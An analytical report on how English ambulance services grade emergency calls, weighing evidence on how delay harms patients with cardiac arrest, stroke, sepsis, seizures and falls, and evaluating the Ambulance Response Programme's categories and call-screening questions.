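The best evidence on timing comes from CRASH-2, an international trial that gave 20,211 injured patients either tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clots to last, or a placebo. Among patients treated within an hour of injury, 5.3% of the tranexamic acid group and 7.7% of the placebo group bled to death. Among those treated between one and three hours after injury, the figures were 4.8% and 6.1%. After three hours the drug seemed to do harm, with 4.4% of the tranexamic acid group bleeding to death, against 3.1% of the placebo group. Ambulance crews can give the drug, so a faster response can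 get it to patients before its benefit disappears.

This evidence does not support a single deadline. Cuthbertson and Drummond found no high-quality evidence for the "golden hour", emergency doctors' long-standing idea that injured patients must reach definitive care within an hour. They still concluded that timely care matters for patients with particular injuries.

### Heart attack

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot completely blocks an artery that supplies the heart. The muscle beyond the clot dies over several hours. The main treatment is to open the artery with a small balloon, which only a specialist hospital team can do.

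In 2004 De Luca and colleagues reported that each half-hour between the start of symptoms and the opening of the artery raised the risk of death within a year by about 7.5%. If the effect is steady over time, a three-minute delay would raise the risk by about 0.7%. Among patients with a 6% risk of dying within the year, that would mean about four extra deaths in 10,000. An hour's delay would mean roughly one extra death in 100.

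The first responder's arrival time is a poor measure of this wait. Suppose a paramedic in a car reaches a patient after seven minutes and an ambulance arrives after 18. Loading the patient, driving to the specialist centre, handing over and opening the artery take another 70 minutes. The artery is open after 88 minutes, and the response meets both of the old Red standards. If a single ambulance arrives after ten minutes instead, the artery is open after 80 minutes, but the response misses the eight-minute target.

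A quick first responder can still help patients having a heart attack, because it can turn into a cardiac arrest at any moment and a crew already in the room can give a shock almost at once. In the English research from the 1990s, eight of the 58 patients who arrested in front of a crew survived (13.8%), compared with 1.8% of those who arrested before one arrived.

However, the risk during any one wait is small. In the South West pilot, 118 of the 44,060 people who called about chest pain or similar symptoms (about one in 370) had a cardiac arrest. Nearly half of those arrests happened with the crew on the scene, and crews restored a pulse in 22 of the 118 patients. A responder with a defibrillator is therefore valuable for chest pain, but most of these callers urgently need a heart tracing, pain relief and a vehicle that can take them to the right hospital.

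### Stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the rest are bleeds. The patient needs a brain scan before doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug could kill someone with a bleed. A specialist can also pull a clot out of a large artery through a tube. An ordinary ambulance has no brain scanner, and its crew can't give either treatment.

In 2014, Emberson and colleagues combined nine randomised trials of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. When treatment began within three hours of the start of symptoms, 32.9% of patients given the drug recovered with no significant disability, compared with 23.1% of those not given it. When treatment began between three and four and a half hours, the figures were 35.3% and 30.1%, so the gain fell from 9.8 percentage points to 5.2.

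If those two groups received treatment about 90 minutes apart on average, each ten minutes of delay left roughly one more person in 200 with a significant disability. This is a rough estimate, because the patients who arrived early differed in other ways from those who arrived late. It suggests that a three-minute delay matters little to a stroke patient but half an hour matters a good deal.

The benefit does not show up in death rates. Alteplase did not reduce mortality at three months, since it caused some fatal bleeding.

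Another way to save time is to take the scanner to the patient. In an American trial that Grotta and colleagues published in 2021, services alternated between weeks with a stroke ambulance that carried a scanner and weeks with ordinary ambulances. Eligible patients typically received the drug 72 minutes after their symptoms began in the stroke ambulance weeks and 108 minutes after in the ordinary weeks. At three months, 55% of the first group and 44% of the second had no significant disability. More of the eligible patients also received the drug in the stroke ambulance weeks, so the extra speed accounts for only part of the improvement.

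For an ordinary ambulance service, the useful measure is the time from the call to the scan and the drug. A responder on a motorcycle who arrives in six minutes and then waits for an ambulance may not shorten that time.

### Sepsis and seizures

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The main treatments are antibiotics and fluids, and some ambulance crews can start both. In 2017 Seymour and colleagues reported that, in New York State hospitals, each extra hour taken to complete a standard set of treatments was associated with 4% higher odds of death. On that estimate, ten minutes would change the odds by less than 1%.

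A Dutch trial called PHANTASi tested whether ambulance crews could save lives by giving the antibiotics themselves. One group typically received them 26 minutes before reaching hospital, and the other 70 minutes after arriving. Despite this difference of about an hour and a half, 8% of each group died within 28 days. Few of the patients were in septic shock, where blood pressure falls dangerously low, so the trial provides little evidence about them. For most other patients, the risk of death seems to stay the same over minutes of delay and rise slowly over hours.

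Most seizures stop by themselves within two or three minutes, before any crew could arrive. But a seizure that lasts longer than five minutes is much less likely to stop without treatment, and after about half an hour it may injure the brain. Ambulance crews carry drugs that can end it. In a 2001 trial by Alldredge and colleagues, paramedics treated 205 adults who had been fitting for at least five minutes. The seizure had ended by arrival at hospital in 59% of those given lorazepam, 43% of those given diazepam and 21% of those given a placebo.

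The drugs clearly work, but the trial did not compare fast ambulances with slow ones. Asking whether the patient is still fitting lets the call handler separate most of the patients who would gain little from a faster ambulance from those who would gain a lot. A few apparent seizures are cardiac arrests, in which the patient may twitch as the brain loses its blood supply. The South West service recorded 31 cardiac arrests among 11,892 calls about fitting, and crews restored a pulse in six of those patients.

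### Falls and the long lie

An older person who falls and cannot get up may spend hours on the floor, which ambulance staff call a long lie. Pressure damages the skin and muscle, the damaged muscle releases substances that can harm the kidneys, and the person may become cold and dehydrated. These complications usually develop over hours. A crew can relieve pain, check for a broken hip and lift the person. They often don't need to take the person to hospital.

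Lying on the floor for a long time after a fall is common among the very old. Fleming and Brayne followed 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge for a year and reported in 2008 that 30% of those who fell had lain on the floor for an hour or more. People who stay down longest are often already the frailest, so it is hard to tell how much of their later illness the wait causes.

Delay affects pain differently from the complications. Pain begins at once, and the 70th minute of an untreated broken hip may be as unpleasant as the seventh. If so, cutting an hour from one patient's wait prevents about as much pain as cutting six minutes from each of ten patients' waits. Shortening the wait for a Green call did not count towards the old national targets.

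### The pooled evidence

*Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival* (Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent attempt to combine the research. The review was open to studies of any kind of ambulance patient and included 115, with 691,056 patients in total. Of these studies, 87 concerned cardiac arrest, 13 trauma, four cardiac arrest caused by injury, three drowning, and eight mixed or unspecified patients. All but two of the 115 were observational.

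Only 47 studies examined the association between response time and survival. Their methods differed too much for one overall estimate, so Hansen and colleagues pooled 39 sets of results within five groups. In the table, heterogeneity is the share of the variation between studies that chance would not explain.

| Patients | Studies | Number of patients | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Heterogeneity |
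|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 27 | 140,757 | 1.02 (0.86 to 1.21) | 99.6% |
| Cardiac arrest caused by injury | 2 | 8,514 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02) | 16.4% |
| Trauma | 5 | 22,400 | 1.21 (0.80 to 1.84) | 75.0% |
| Drowning | 2 | 570 | 0.87 (0.68 to 1.13) | 68.7% |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 235,736 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07) | 98.9% |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the pooled results shows a clear association. This is inconsistent with the article's abstract, which reports a "positive correlation in selected populations". Hansen and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest grade on a standard four-level scale, and concluded that nobody should base decisions on it.

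The result for cardiac arrest is only a weak challenge to the research from Japan and Australia. The 27 studies disagree so much (heterogeneity of 99.6%) that their average means little. Some researchers report the odds ratio for each minute lost, which is below 1 if speed helps, while others report it for each minute saved, which is above 1. Mixing the two would pull the average towards 1. The article calls the pooled ratios comparable but does not explain how it dealt with this difference. Its largest study had 182,895 patients, so the Japanese analysis of 553,426 does not seem to be among the 115 studies.

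For other emergencies, the review mainly shows how little research there is. It has no separate group for heart attack, stroke, sepsis, seizures or falls. Its main outcome was survival, which would miss most of what a stroke patient gains from a faster response and nearly all of what someone with a broken hip gains. Hansen and colleagues suggest that response time may not matter much for the vast majority of ambulance calls. That is plausible if it means that arriving a few minutes sooner rarely affects survival, but the pooled results can't establish it.

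The table below therefore relies mainly on research into each condition. The third column gives the timescale on which a delay makes a noticeable difference to a typical patient.

| Condition | What speed buys | Scale of delay that matters | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | Survival, with less brain damage | Minutes | Strong that sooner is better; the gain per minute varies between studies |
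| Choking or a closing airway | Oxygen before the heart stops | Minutes | Clear physiology, few measurements |
| Heavy bleeding that a crew can reach | Less blood loss, survival | Minutes | Clear physiology, some observational support |
| Other major injury | Earlier surgery, drugs and pain relief | Tens of minutes to hours | Mixed for response time; strong for early tranexamic acid |
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | More surviving heart muscle; a defibrillator at hand | Tens of minutes to hospital treatment | Good for hospital treatment, weak for the first responder |
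| Stroke | Less disability | Tens of minutes to hospital treatment | Strong for hospital treatment, weak for the first responder |
| Sepsis | Earlier antibiotics and fluids | Hours, probably less in septic shock | Moderate; a trial of antibiotics in the ambulance found no survival gain |
| Seizure lasting over five minutes | An end to the seizure, less risk of brain injury | Minutes to tens of minutes | Strong for the drugs, weak for response time |
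| Fall with a long lie | Less pain, fewer complications | Hours for complications; pain from the start | Weak for complications; the relief of pain is not in doubt |

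## Defining categories by what a delay costs

A group of ambulance clinicians and call-software specialists had to turn what they knew about individual conditions into rules for sorting calls, to replace Red and Green. They began by asking how much extra waiting would change a patient's outcome. The table shows their categories as Turner and colleagues set them out.

| Category | Extra wait that matters | Death rate | Examples |
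|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | One minute is likely to affect the outcome | High | Cardiac arrest, blocked airway, unconscious with noisy breathing |
| 2, emergency | Fifteen minutes is likely to | Lower | Probable heart attack, stroke, sepsis, major burns |
| 3, urgent | An hour or more might | Very low or zero | Smaller burns, abdominal pain, uncomplicated diabetic problems |
| 4, non-urgent | None given | None given | Transport requests from doctors, calls suitable for telephone advice |

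The second column tests time-sensitivity, which only makes sense for groups of patients. Most people in cardiac arrest die however soon the ambulance comes, so one extra minute makes no difference to them. But if 7.9% survive and each minute cuts the odds of survival by 9%, as in the Japanese research, an extra minute means about seven more deaths among 1,000 patients. For stroke patients who can have the clot-dissolving drug, the trials suggest that a 15-minute delay leaves seven or eight more in 1,000 with a significant disability. Death and disability are different losses, but on these figures a one-minute delay in Category 1 harms a similar number of people per 1,000 to a 15-minute delay in Category 2.

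The definitions don't specify how large an effect must be to count. "Might" is also a very weak condition, since an hour's wait might affect almost anyone.

NHS England then dropped most of the test from its official wording. Its *Ambulance Response Programme Clinical Coding Trial* (2016), a letter to the health minister Philip Dunne, keeps the one-minute test for Category 1 but omits the 15-minute and one-hour tests. The paper NHS England put to its board in March 2017 does the same. Both documents reserve Category 2 for conditions where "there is evidence to support early dispatch", without specifying how early.

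### Sorting the codes without outcome data

Call handlers can use the categories only if every code the software can produce is assigned to one. The old Red 2 category alone contained 1,842 codes. The original plan was to review only those, but the programme's expert group decided that moving codes out of Red 2 sensibly also meant reconsidering the categories they might move to. In November and December 2015, one team reviewed the codes in AMPDS and another reviewed those in NHS Pathways.

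Ideally, the teams would have looked up what happened to the patients behind each code, but they had little outcome data. They used proxies instead, which the London Ambulance Service had already tried in a review of its own:

- the percentage of patients in cardiac arrest, either when the crew arrived or while it was there
- the percentage whom crews took to hospital with blue lights or a pre-alert, which is a warning to the hospital to prepare for a very sick patient
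- the percentage whom crews took to hospital at all (the conveyance rate)
- the percentage of calls that staff closed by telephone, without sending a vehicle

The first two proxies were meant to pick out the most serious calls, and the last the least serious. The teams set thresholds for each proxy and relaxed some as they worked. At this stage there were only three levels of urgency, soon named Red, Amber and Green. Amber and Green had subgroups for the kind of help the patient needed.

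| Group | In cardiac arrest | Main other thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Over 5% | Pulse restored in over 5% of resuscitation attempts; pre-alert for over 50% of those taken to hospital |
| Amber: assess, treat, transport | 1% to 5% | Over 60% taken to hospital (first set at 80%), 15% of them with a pre-alert |
| Amber: assess, transport | 0.1% to 0.5% | Same as above |
| Amber: assess, treat | 0.1% to 0.5% | Over 60% treated without going to hospital |
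| Green: visit or transport | Under 0.1% | Pre-alerts very rare (under 1% or 2%) |
| Green: telephone | Under 0.1% | Over 65% closed by telephone (first set at 80%) |

The thresholds could not categorise every code. For example, a code with a cardiac arrest rate of 0.7% fits none of the rows. The teams also found that most codes covered a mixture of patients, and that few had a very high or very low rate of conveyance or telephone closure. The arrest rate was the most useful proxy.

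When the data were too thin to place a code with confidence, the teams were to put it in the higher category until better data arrived. They could also depart from the thresholds for other reasons. They considered coroners' reports on preventing future deaths. They allowed for reputation, since the public expects to see an ambulance at a burning building even if nobody has reported an injury. They could give a child or a very old person a faster response than another patient with the same condition, and move a painful injury up because good care includes prompt pain relief.

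They also considered how common each code was. Moving a rare code into a more urgent category hardly delays other patients, but moving a very common one sends out thousands more vehicles ahead of those for other patients.

A simulation in Wales estimated that effect. The Welsh ambulance service also uses AMPDS and sorts the codes by a similar method, but into its own categories. *Welsh Ambulance Services NHS Trust (WAST) provider update* (Baglole, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) reports what the simulation predicted if Wales adopted England's placements. With 2021's calls and vehicles, the median wait in Amber 1, the Welsh equivalent of Category 2, rose from 57 minutes to 66, while the share of top-category calls reached within eight minutes rose only from 47% to 49%. Some codes would have moved down, but the top category would have grown overall, which probably explains the longer waits below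 it.

The two English teams compared their results by estimating the share of calls each would put in Red. The shares differed greatly at first, although patients with the same problem should get the same priority whichever software the call handler uses. Both teams revised their lists, then met to agree on the most dangerous conditions, including choking, sepsis, bleeding and "fitting now". Afterwards, the estimated Red share was between 5.7% and 6.6% in all the data they checked.

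### One code, from the data to a category

The AMPDS code 12D02 shows how the procedure works and how judgement can override it. The 12 refers to the set of questions about fits, and D02 means that the patient is fitting continuously or having one fit after another.

The arrest rate comes first. In four English services, 48 of the 25,039 callers whose problem the handler recorded as fitting had a cardiac arrest, or 0.19%. That is far below the 5% threshold for Red and just inside the range for Amber. (The figure covers everyone who was fitting or had been, so the rate for 12D02 itself may differ.)

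The Welsh Ambulance Services NHS Trust's review of its codes gives conveyance and telephone closure rates for code 12D02. In 2019 the Welsh service received 5,061 of these calls. Crews took 3,295 of the patients (65%) to hospital, and staff closed only 48 calls (1%) by telephone. Those rates rule out the telephone group and fit "assess, transport". On the numbers alone, 12D02 is an Amber code.

England put long seizures in the top category, although few of these patients have a cardiac arrest. The main reason for hurrying, which cardiac arrest rates don't measure, is that a long seizure may not stop until a crew gives drugs, so many patients could be harmed by waiting.

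Wales tried a compromise, leaving the code in Amber 1 and relying on the call handler to upgrade the call manually if the patient was still fitting after 20 minutes. If the handler forgot, the call stayed in Amber 1. In 2021 the clinical definition of a prolonged seizure changed from 20 minutes to five, and Baglole and colleagues concluded that practically all of these calls would now need the upgrade. In the first half of 2022, only 376 of 3,034 patients had a response within 20 minutes. The Welsh service decided to move the code to its top category.

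A good argument against that placement is that it sends a very fast response to many people who turn out not to need it, in order to reach the minority whose seizures continue. In the West Midlands, "fitting now" was the opening description for 4,469 of 15,478 Category 1 incidents (29%), slightly more than the 4,359 described as an actual or imminent cardiac arrest. Crews said that most of the patients reported as fitting had stopped before the crew arrived.

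England and Wales also disagreed about other codes. Wales put unconscious overdose patients who were breathing normally in its top category, while England put them in Category 2. For chest pain in an alert patient over 35 with normal breathing and colour, Wales used Amber 1 and England used Category 3. In both cases the Welsh reviewers later agreed with England. Altogether they proposed changing 164 of 1,909 codes. Two expert panels with similar data can evidently reach different answers, so the categories depend on judgement as well as measurement.

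### Where a high arrest rate misleads

Call handlers could choose "death unexpected" as an opening description. Of 588 calls with this description, 201 (34.2%) proved to be cardiac arrests, compared with 16.3% of calls that the opening questions had marked as Red 1. By the 5% threshold, calls with this description should get the fastest response.

The programme gave this call description a lower priority. Turner and colleagues write that other information from these calls suggests most of the patients were beyond saving, though outcome data should confirm this. Figures from the South West support their view: crews there recorded 452 cardiac arrests under this description and did not restore a pulse in any of them. If the true success rate were even 1%, 452 failures in a row would happen only about once in a hundred times. The slower response may have taken away a few patients' chance of resuscitation,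 but it can't plausibly explain the whole result.

A faster ambulance could no longer help these patients, just as it could no longer help Daniel after his tenth minute. The teams' thresholds included a safeguard, as a code could be Red only if crews also restored a pulse in more than 5% of resuscitation attempts. That condition matters more here than the arrest rate because it concerns whether treatment can still work.

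The next table compares the two measures for other opening descriptions in the South West, using 13 months of calls.

| Opening description | Calls | In cardiac arrest | Pulse restored, per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 14,910 | 18.3% | 8.0 |
| Unconscious, without noisy breathing | 18,053 | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| Breathing problem | 40,700 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Chest pain or similar | 44,060 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
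| Fitting | 11,892 | 0.3% | 0.5 |

Ranking the descriptions by arrest rate gives a sensible order, apart from unexpected deaths. Red 1 calls have the most arrests and the most patients whom crews revive. The arrest rate is therefore a reasonable way to find the top category, provided someone checks for groups of patients who are already dead. It is much less useful further down the table, where it can't distinguish conditions that harm people without stopping their hearts. For example, a stroke patient can lose the ability to speak while the ambulance is on its way and never appear in the arrest figures.

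Whether a patient is taken to hospital is a poor guide to urgency. A patient with a broken wrist may need to go there for an X-ray but still be able to wait. When the trial services later used the new categories, crews in the West Midlands took 64% of Category 1 patients to hospital, compared with 72% of the Category 3 patients whom the software had marked as needing transport.

A low conveyance rate can be a sign that a fast response works. Someone unconscious from low blood sugar can recover at home once a crew has treated them. In Wales, crews took only 43% of the 251 patients given this code to hospital in 2020, yet the reviewers moved the code to the top category because the condition can kill quickly.

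None of the proxies measures the effect of a delay. The arrest rate and pre-alerts mostly reflect how ill the patients were, while conveyance and telephone closure reflect what staff decided to do. The teams' definition was based on time-sensitivity, but their data were mainly about severity, so they had to use clinical knowledge to judge how much a delay would matter. Some found it hard to place a code until they knew how long patients in each category would wait. The expert group then supplied time limits, which the teams used in their second round.

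### A middle category with most of the calls in it

Phase 2.1 of the ARP, which sorted calls into Red, Amber and Green, began in Yorkshire and the South West in April 2016 and in the West Midlands in June. It cut the share of calls that needed a response within eight minutes from about half to between 5% and 9%, but put most of the others into Amber. Phase 2.2, which used Categories 1 to 4, replaced it that autumn. The table gives each category's share of calls in both phases.

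| | West Midlands | South West | Yorkshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 2.1** | | | |
| Red | 6.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Amber | 86.1% | 76.1% | 72.9% |
| Green | 15.1% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| **Phase 2.2** | | | |
| Category 1 | 6.9% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Category 2 | 41.5% | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Category 3 | 42.9% | 37.4% | 22.6% |
| Category 4 | 8.7% | 9.3% | 12.7% |

(The Phase 2.1 figures for the West Midlands add up to 107%, so at least one is wrong. If the Red and Green shares are right, Amber was about 79%.)

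At least seven in ten calls were in Amber, so the category was of very little use to dispatchers in deciding whom to help first. A person having a heart attack could be in the same queue as someone with a much less urgent problem. Control room staff invented their own ways of picking out the sickest patients, which added to their work. Ambulance crews complained that patients with strokes and major heart attacks were waiting too long.

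The three subgroups did not help, because they described what kind of response a patient needed rather than how soon. They also made the dispatcher's job harder, because if an Amber patient needed to go to hospital, the clock would stop only when the vehicle that took them there reached them. Sending any nearby car would no longer stop it.

Before the trial, the reviewers estimated that Amber would take between 55% and 73% of calls. Their thresholds made a large middle group likely. A code could qualify for Green only if its arrest rate was below 0.1%, and the average for all calls outside Red 1 was 0.19% across the four services that supplied arrest figures. The rule of placing uncertain codes in a higher category would also have moved more calls into Amber.

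For Phase 2.2, the reviewers kept the same Red codes but renamed them Category 1. They split Amber into Categories 2 and 3, with a longer time limit for Category 3. In NHS Pathways, they could move whole families of codes at once. They put one family in Category 2 because the trial had shown that these patients could acceptably wait up to 19 minutes. They put another in Category 3 because ambulance services reported that such patients had safely waited as long as 45 minutes.

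This was better evidence than the proxies because it came from patients who had waited, but it was limited to what the services could observe. A patient can wait 45 minutes without anyone reporting an incident and still end up worse off than after a 15-minute wait.

The reasoning for Category 4 was weaker because it relied on how long an overstretched service took to reach patients, not on whether the wait was harmless. The reviewers moved a few Green codes up to Category 3 because the patients needed help within an hour. They put most of the others into Category 4 because services were already taking longer than an hour or two to reach those patients.

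The split gave dispatchers a more useful order of priority. Category 2 was still the largest group in two of the three services, and in Yorkshire it had more than half of all calls, a bigger share than Red 2 had in the old national scheme. It did contain fewer codes, 1,092 against Red 2's 1,842, but what matters to a dispatcher is how many patients are in the queue. (The summary of the evaluation gives the range for Category 2 as 42% to 56%, slightly wider than the detailed figures.)

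The shares also differed between services far more than the reviewers had intended. Yorkshire, which used AMPDS, put 11.2% of calls in Category 1, while the West Midlands, which used NHS Pathways, put 6.9% there. Differences in how sick patients were probably don't explain the whole gap. Turner and colleagues think the two software systems are the most likely explanation. If so, some callers with the same problem got different priorities depending on where they lived.

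### Objections from the control room and the road

Control room staff liked the new system more than ambulance crews did. In a survey during Phase 2.1, 52 of 60 control room staff (87%) said that fewer eight-minute calls had made it easier to give patients the right priority. Dispatchers in Yorkshire said the control room was calmer and they had more time to choose the right vehicle.

Crews were divided on the new categories. Of 584 who answered a question about Red calls, 46% thought the categories had made these calls easier to identify accurately and 35% thought they had made it harder. For Amber calls, 44% thought accuracy had got worse and 38% thought it had improved.

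A further survey after the change to Phase 2.2 drew only 124 replies, too few for useful percentages, but crews consistently commented that Category 1 contained too many patients who did not belong there. Besides people whose fits had stopped, they mentioned people with nosebleeds, children under five whose symptoms sounded alarming over the telephone, and drunk people whose noisy breathing had triggered the highest priority.

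Crews were mainly concerned that, when the service was busy, vehicles went to Category 1 calls that turned out to be minor while seriously ill people in Category 2 waited longer. They also questioned how patients were ranked in the lower categories. Some reported that old people with fractures after a fall were in Category 4 while people with cut fingers were in Category 3.

These comments call for some caution because crews meet the patient and learn things the call handler could not have known. A child who looks well when the ambulance arrives may still have been a reasonable Category 1 call on the information available. The respondents were also a small, self-selected part of a workforce of thousands.

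But the call data support part of the complaint. "Fitting now" and the description for young children together accounted for 43% of Category 1 incidents in the West Midlands. In two months of 2016, they accounted for seven of the 570 cardiac arrests there. These calls may still have belonged in Category 1, since preventing cardiac arrest deaths is not the only reason to hurry, but much of the capacity of a category designed around cardiac arrest was going to other patients.

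### Different, but not shown to be better

Turner and colleagues wrote that, without a controlled comparison, they could say only that the new model was different from the old one, not whether it was better or worse. Comparing response times for Category 2 and Red 2 would have meant little, because the two categories contained different patients and the rule for stopping the clock had also changed.

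Another kind of controlled comparison was possible in principle, because seven of the ten large regional services were still using Red and Green during the trial. Researchers could have compared those services with the trial services without using the categories, by looking at survival after cardiac arrest or the time that all stroke patients took to reach hospital. But a modest difference in outcomes would have been hard to detect, because each service's monthly results varied a good deal by chance and Phase 2.2 had been running for only months.

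The available evidence was mixed. The share of top-category calls reached within eight minutes rose in one trial service and fell in another, while waits across all callers changed little. Performance was steadier in the three trial services than in the rest of the country, where it was getting worse, but those services may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the categories.

The services also reported no patient safety incidents that they attributed to the change. This is reassuring about obvious disasters, but it is weaker evidence about the harm the categories were meant to reduce, because staff do not usually file an incident report when a stroke patient recovers a little less well after a longer wait.

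Turner, the evaluation's lead author, was also on both teams that sorted the codes, and so had helped create the categories being assessed. The cautious verdict suggests that this did not lead the evaluators to oversell them.

NHS England's board paper recommended the new codes for the whole country, although it acknowledged that clear conclusions about them were difficult to draw. Its case rested more on the weakness of the existing system than on the trial results. That system had a target of reaching half of all callers within eight minutes and no national time limit for the rest.

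## Spotting the critical few in the first minute

The ARP let call handlers take longer to assess most calls before sending a vehicle. Most patients lose little from a few more minutes of questions, but a person in cardiac arrest may lose any chance of survival. Longer assessment is therefore safe only if handlers first pick out the few patients who can't wait, and they must do so within seconds and without seeing them.

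### The opening questions

In services that use NHS Pathways, the handler first asks whether the patient is breathing. If not, the dispatcher sends a vehicle at once. If the patient is breathing, the handler asks whether they are awake. If they are not, the handler asks whether their breathing is noisy, and if it is, the dispatcher also sends a vehicle at once.

Handlers ask about noise because a person whose heart has just stopped may keep gasping or snoring for a while. Doctors call this agonal breathing. It does the patient little good, but a frightened relative can easily mistake it for normal breathing, so a handler who asked only whether the patient was breathing would often get a misleading yes. Ineffective or agonal breathing occurs in about 40% of cardiac arrests, according to *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Watkins, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

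If these answers don't trigger a dispatch, the handler asks the caller to say exactly what happened and chooses the closest match from the Nature of Call list, which has nearly 60 descriptions, from allergic reactions to eye problems. In the first version, choking and drowning were the only listed problems that triggered an immediate dispatch. For the rest, the dispatcher could wait until the full assessment produced a code or the time allowed for it ran out. Every caller goes through the full assessment, even if a vehicle is already on its way.

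The South West's ambulance service introduced the list in 2012, several years before the ARP pilots. NHS England's January 2026 rules require every trust to use the opening questions and the list. Trusts must also report how many Category 1 calls they identify this way and how long it takes.

### How wide to cast the net

Turner and colleagues analysed 845,350 calls from four services. In the first step, handlers marked 20,622 of these calls as Red 1, mostly because of the answers about breathing and consciousness. The Red 1 calls included 3,353 of the 4,913 cardiac arrests (68.2%), and 16.3% of Red 1 calls were arrests.

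At South Central Ambulance Service, one of the pilot services, handlers were flagging at the first step fewer than 60% of the calls that the full assessment later coded as Red 1. Three-quarters of the calls they missed came under four descriptions: unconscious without noisy breathing, breathing problems, fitting, and stroke or similar problems. To catch more of them, the service began sending a vehicle at once for those four as well, and reported that it was then dispatching to Red 1 calls 15% faster.

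The table applies South Central's policy to the calls from all four services, adding one description at a time.

| Calls that get a vehicle at once | Number of calls | Share of all calls | Arrests caught | Extra calls per extra arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 only | 20,622 | 2.4% | 68.2% | 6 |
| Plus unconscious without noisy breathing | 53,047 | 6.3% | 76.8% | 77 |
| Plus breathing problems | 144,183 | 17.1% | 81.7% | 380 |
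| Plus fitting | 169,222 | 20.0% | 82.6% | 522 |
| Plus stroke | 199,262 | 23.6% | 83.6% | 626 |

Together, the four additions flag 178,640 more calls and identify 755 more arrests, or one for every 237 extra calls. That rate varies widely among the four, with unconscious patients accounting for more than half of the extra arrests but less than a fifth of the extra calls.

South Central chose these descriptions because they often led to a Red 1 code. If the aim had been to find cardiac arrests, "collapse" would have been a better addition than breathing problems, fitting or stroke, since about one in 250 of those calls was an arrest.

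Whether finding the extra arrests justifies the extra dispatches depends on how much time each patient gains and how much other patients lose. Suppose an immediate dispatch brings the ambulance two minutes sooner, 7.9% of patients would otherwise survive, and each minute of delay cuts the odds of survival by 9%, as in the Japanese research. About 11 more of the 755 patients would then survive, six from the 32,425 unconscious patients and five from the other 146,215 calls.

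The dispatches could also lead to deaths by tying up vehicles. On the same assumptions, if they delayed ambulances by an average of half a minute in reaching the 3,353 arrests already identified, the service would lose as many survivors as it gained. This risk is small when vehicles are idle. Most of these callers will need an ambulance anyway, so an early dispatch often just commits the vehicle a few minutes sooner, and the dispatcher can still divert it. On a busy winter evening, though, the extra dispatches could easily cause a half-minute delay. The case for adding unconscious patients is good in either situation, but the case for adding all breathing problems depends heavily on how many vehicles are free.

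This calculation probably undervalues the wider net in one respect. In the South West, crews restored a pulse in 8.6% of arrests among patients with breathing problems and 7.1% among unconscious patients, compared with 4.4% in Red 1. This is partly because half of the arrests in the breathing group happened in front of the crew.

It also counts only cardiac arrests. *The new Red 1 ambulance response time definition* (2017) describes a 2013 change in the South West that expanded Red 1 from people who were neither conscious nor breathing to include others, such as those with a blocked airway or ineffective breathing. The change added 731 patients over two months. About 95% of them never had a cardiac arrest, but 40% were critically unwell by a standard score based on vital signs.

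The evaluation also reports an 11.7% fall in resuscitation attempts and suggests that faster responses prevented some arrests. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because it compares a few weeks in one winter with two months in the next.

### What the full assessment adds

In *Accuracy of Nature of Call screening tool in identifying patients requiring treatment*, Green, Ewings and colleagues compared the initial screening with the full assessment in the same calls. They used 71,363 calls to the South West service between October 2016 and February 2017, after the new categories had led to a revised screening list. Crews attempted resuscitation in 590 of the calls.

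| | Calls put in Category 1 | Treated arrests caught | Share of flagged calls that were treated arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening questions and list | 9,754 | 458 (77.6%) | 4.7% |
| Full assessment | 5,118 | 467 (79.2%) | 9.1% |
| Either | 10,882 | 496 (84.1%) | 4.6% |

The full assessment found only nine more of these patients than the first step did, but it flagged about half as many calls, so it mainly helped by removing false alarms.

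Judging from the figures, the full assessment gave a lower category in 5,764 calls, and 29 of those patients (one in 199) needed resuscitation. Green and colleagues advise against downgrading these calls automatically. It might be reasonable to keep the vehicle moving unless a more urgent call needs it, rather than recall it whenever the category drops.

Neither step identified the remaining 94 patients. Before the ARP, many of them would have had an early ambulance anyway, because dispatchers sent vehicles quickly to almost everyone. The true number of missed patients may be higher, since the registry covers only people whom crews tried to resuscitate and would omit anyone whom a delay had left beyond help.

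### Why the results vary

The first step worked much better in some services than in others. The next table shows the share of calls eventually coded as Red 1 that handlers had already flagged through the opening questions or a report of choking or drowning, with and without South Central's four descriptions.

| Service | Flagged at the first step | With the four extra descriptions |
|---|---|---|
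| North East | 45.1% | 78.1% |
| South Central | 45.7% | 77.5% |
| South East Coast | 47.5% | 79.8% |
| West Midlands | 74.5% | 95.6% |

Part of the gap comes from record-keeping. Calls transferred from NHS 111 arrive with a code, and only the West Midlands also gave them a Nature of Call description. But leaving out every call with no description, or with one outside the Red groups, raises the three lower figures only to between 51% and 56%. Turner and colleagues could not explain the rest of the gap. They found that the share of actual cardiac arrests that handlers marked as Red 1 varied similarly, from 39.9% to 78.6% across four services.

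False alarms happen partly because call handlers ask about noisy breathing. Callers can describe a drunk person's heavy snoring and a dying person's gasping in much the same way, which is why crews complained about drunk patients. Control room staff had a better opinion of the questions. About two-thirds of the 108 who answered a survey thought the questions identified life-threatening calls most or all of the time.

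The questions also interrupt what callers expect to say. Call handlers told Kirby, Voss and Benger (2023) that callers don't expect a question about breathing first and often miss it. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, examined recordings of 38 calls about patients who were alive when the call began but had a cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. In half of them, the caller gave the reason for the call while the handler was still trying to ask the questions.

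One caller said that the patient was breathing normally, then began to explain that she had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The handler accepted the first answer and moved on, and the call initially went into Category 2. Another caller was outside a pub while the patient was inside, and the handler needed several exchanges to learn that the caller couldn't tell whether the man inside was breathing.

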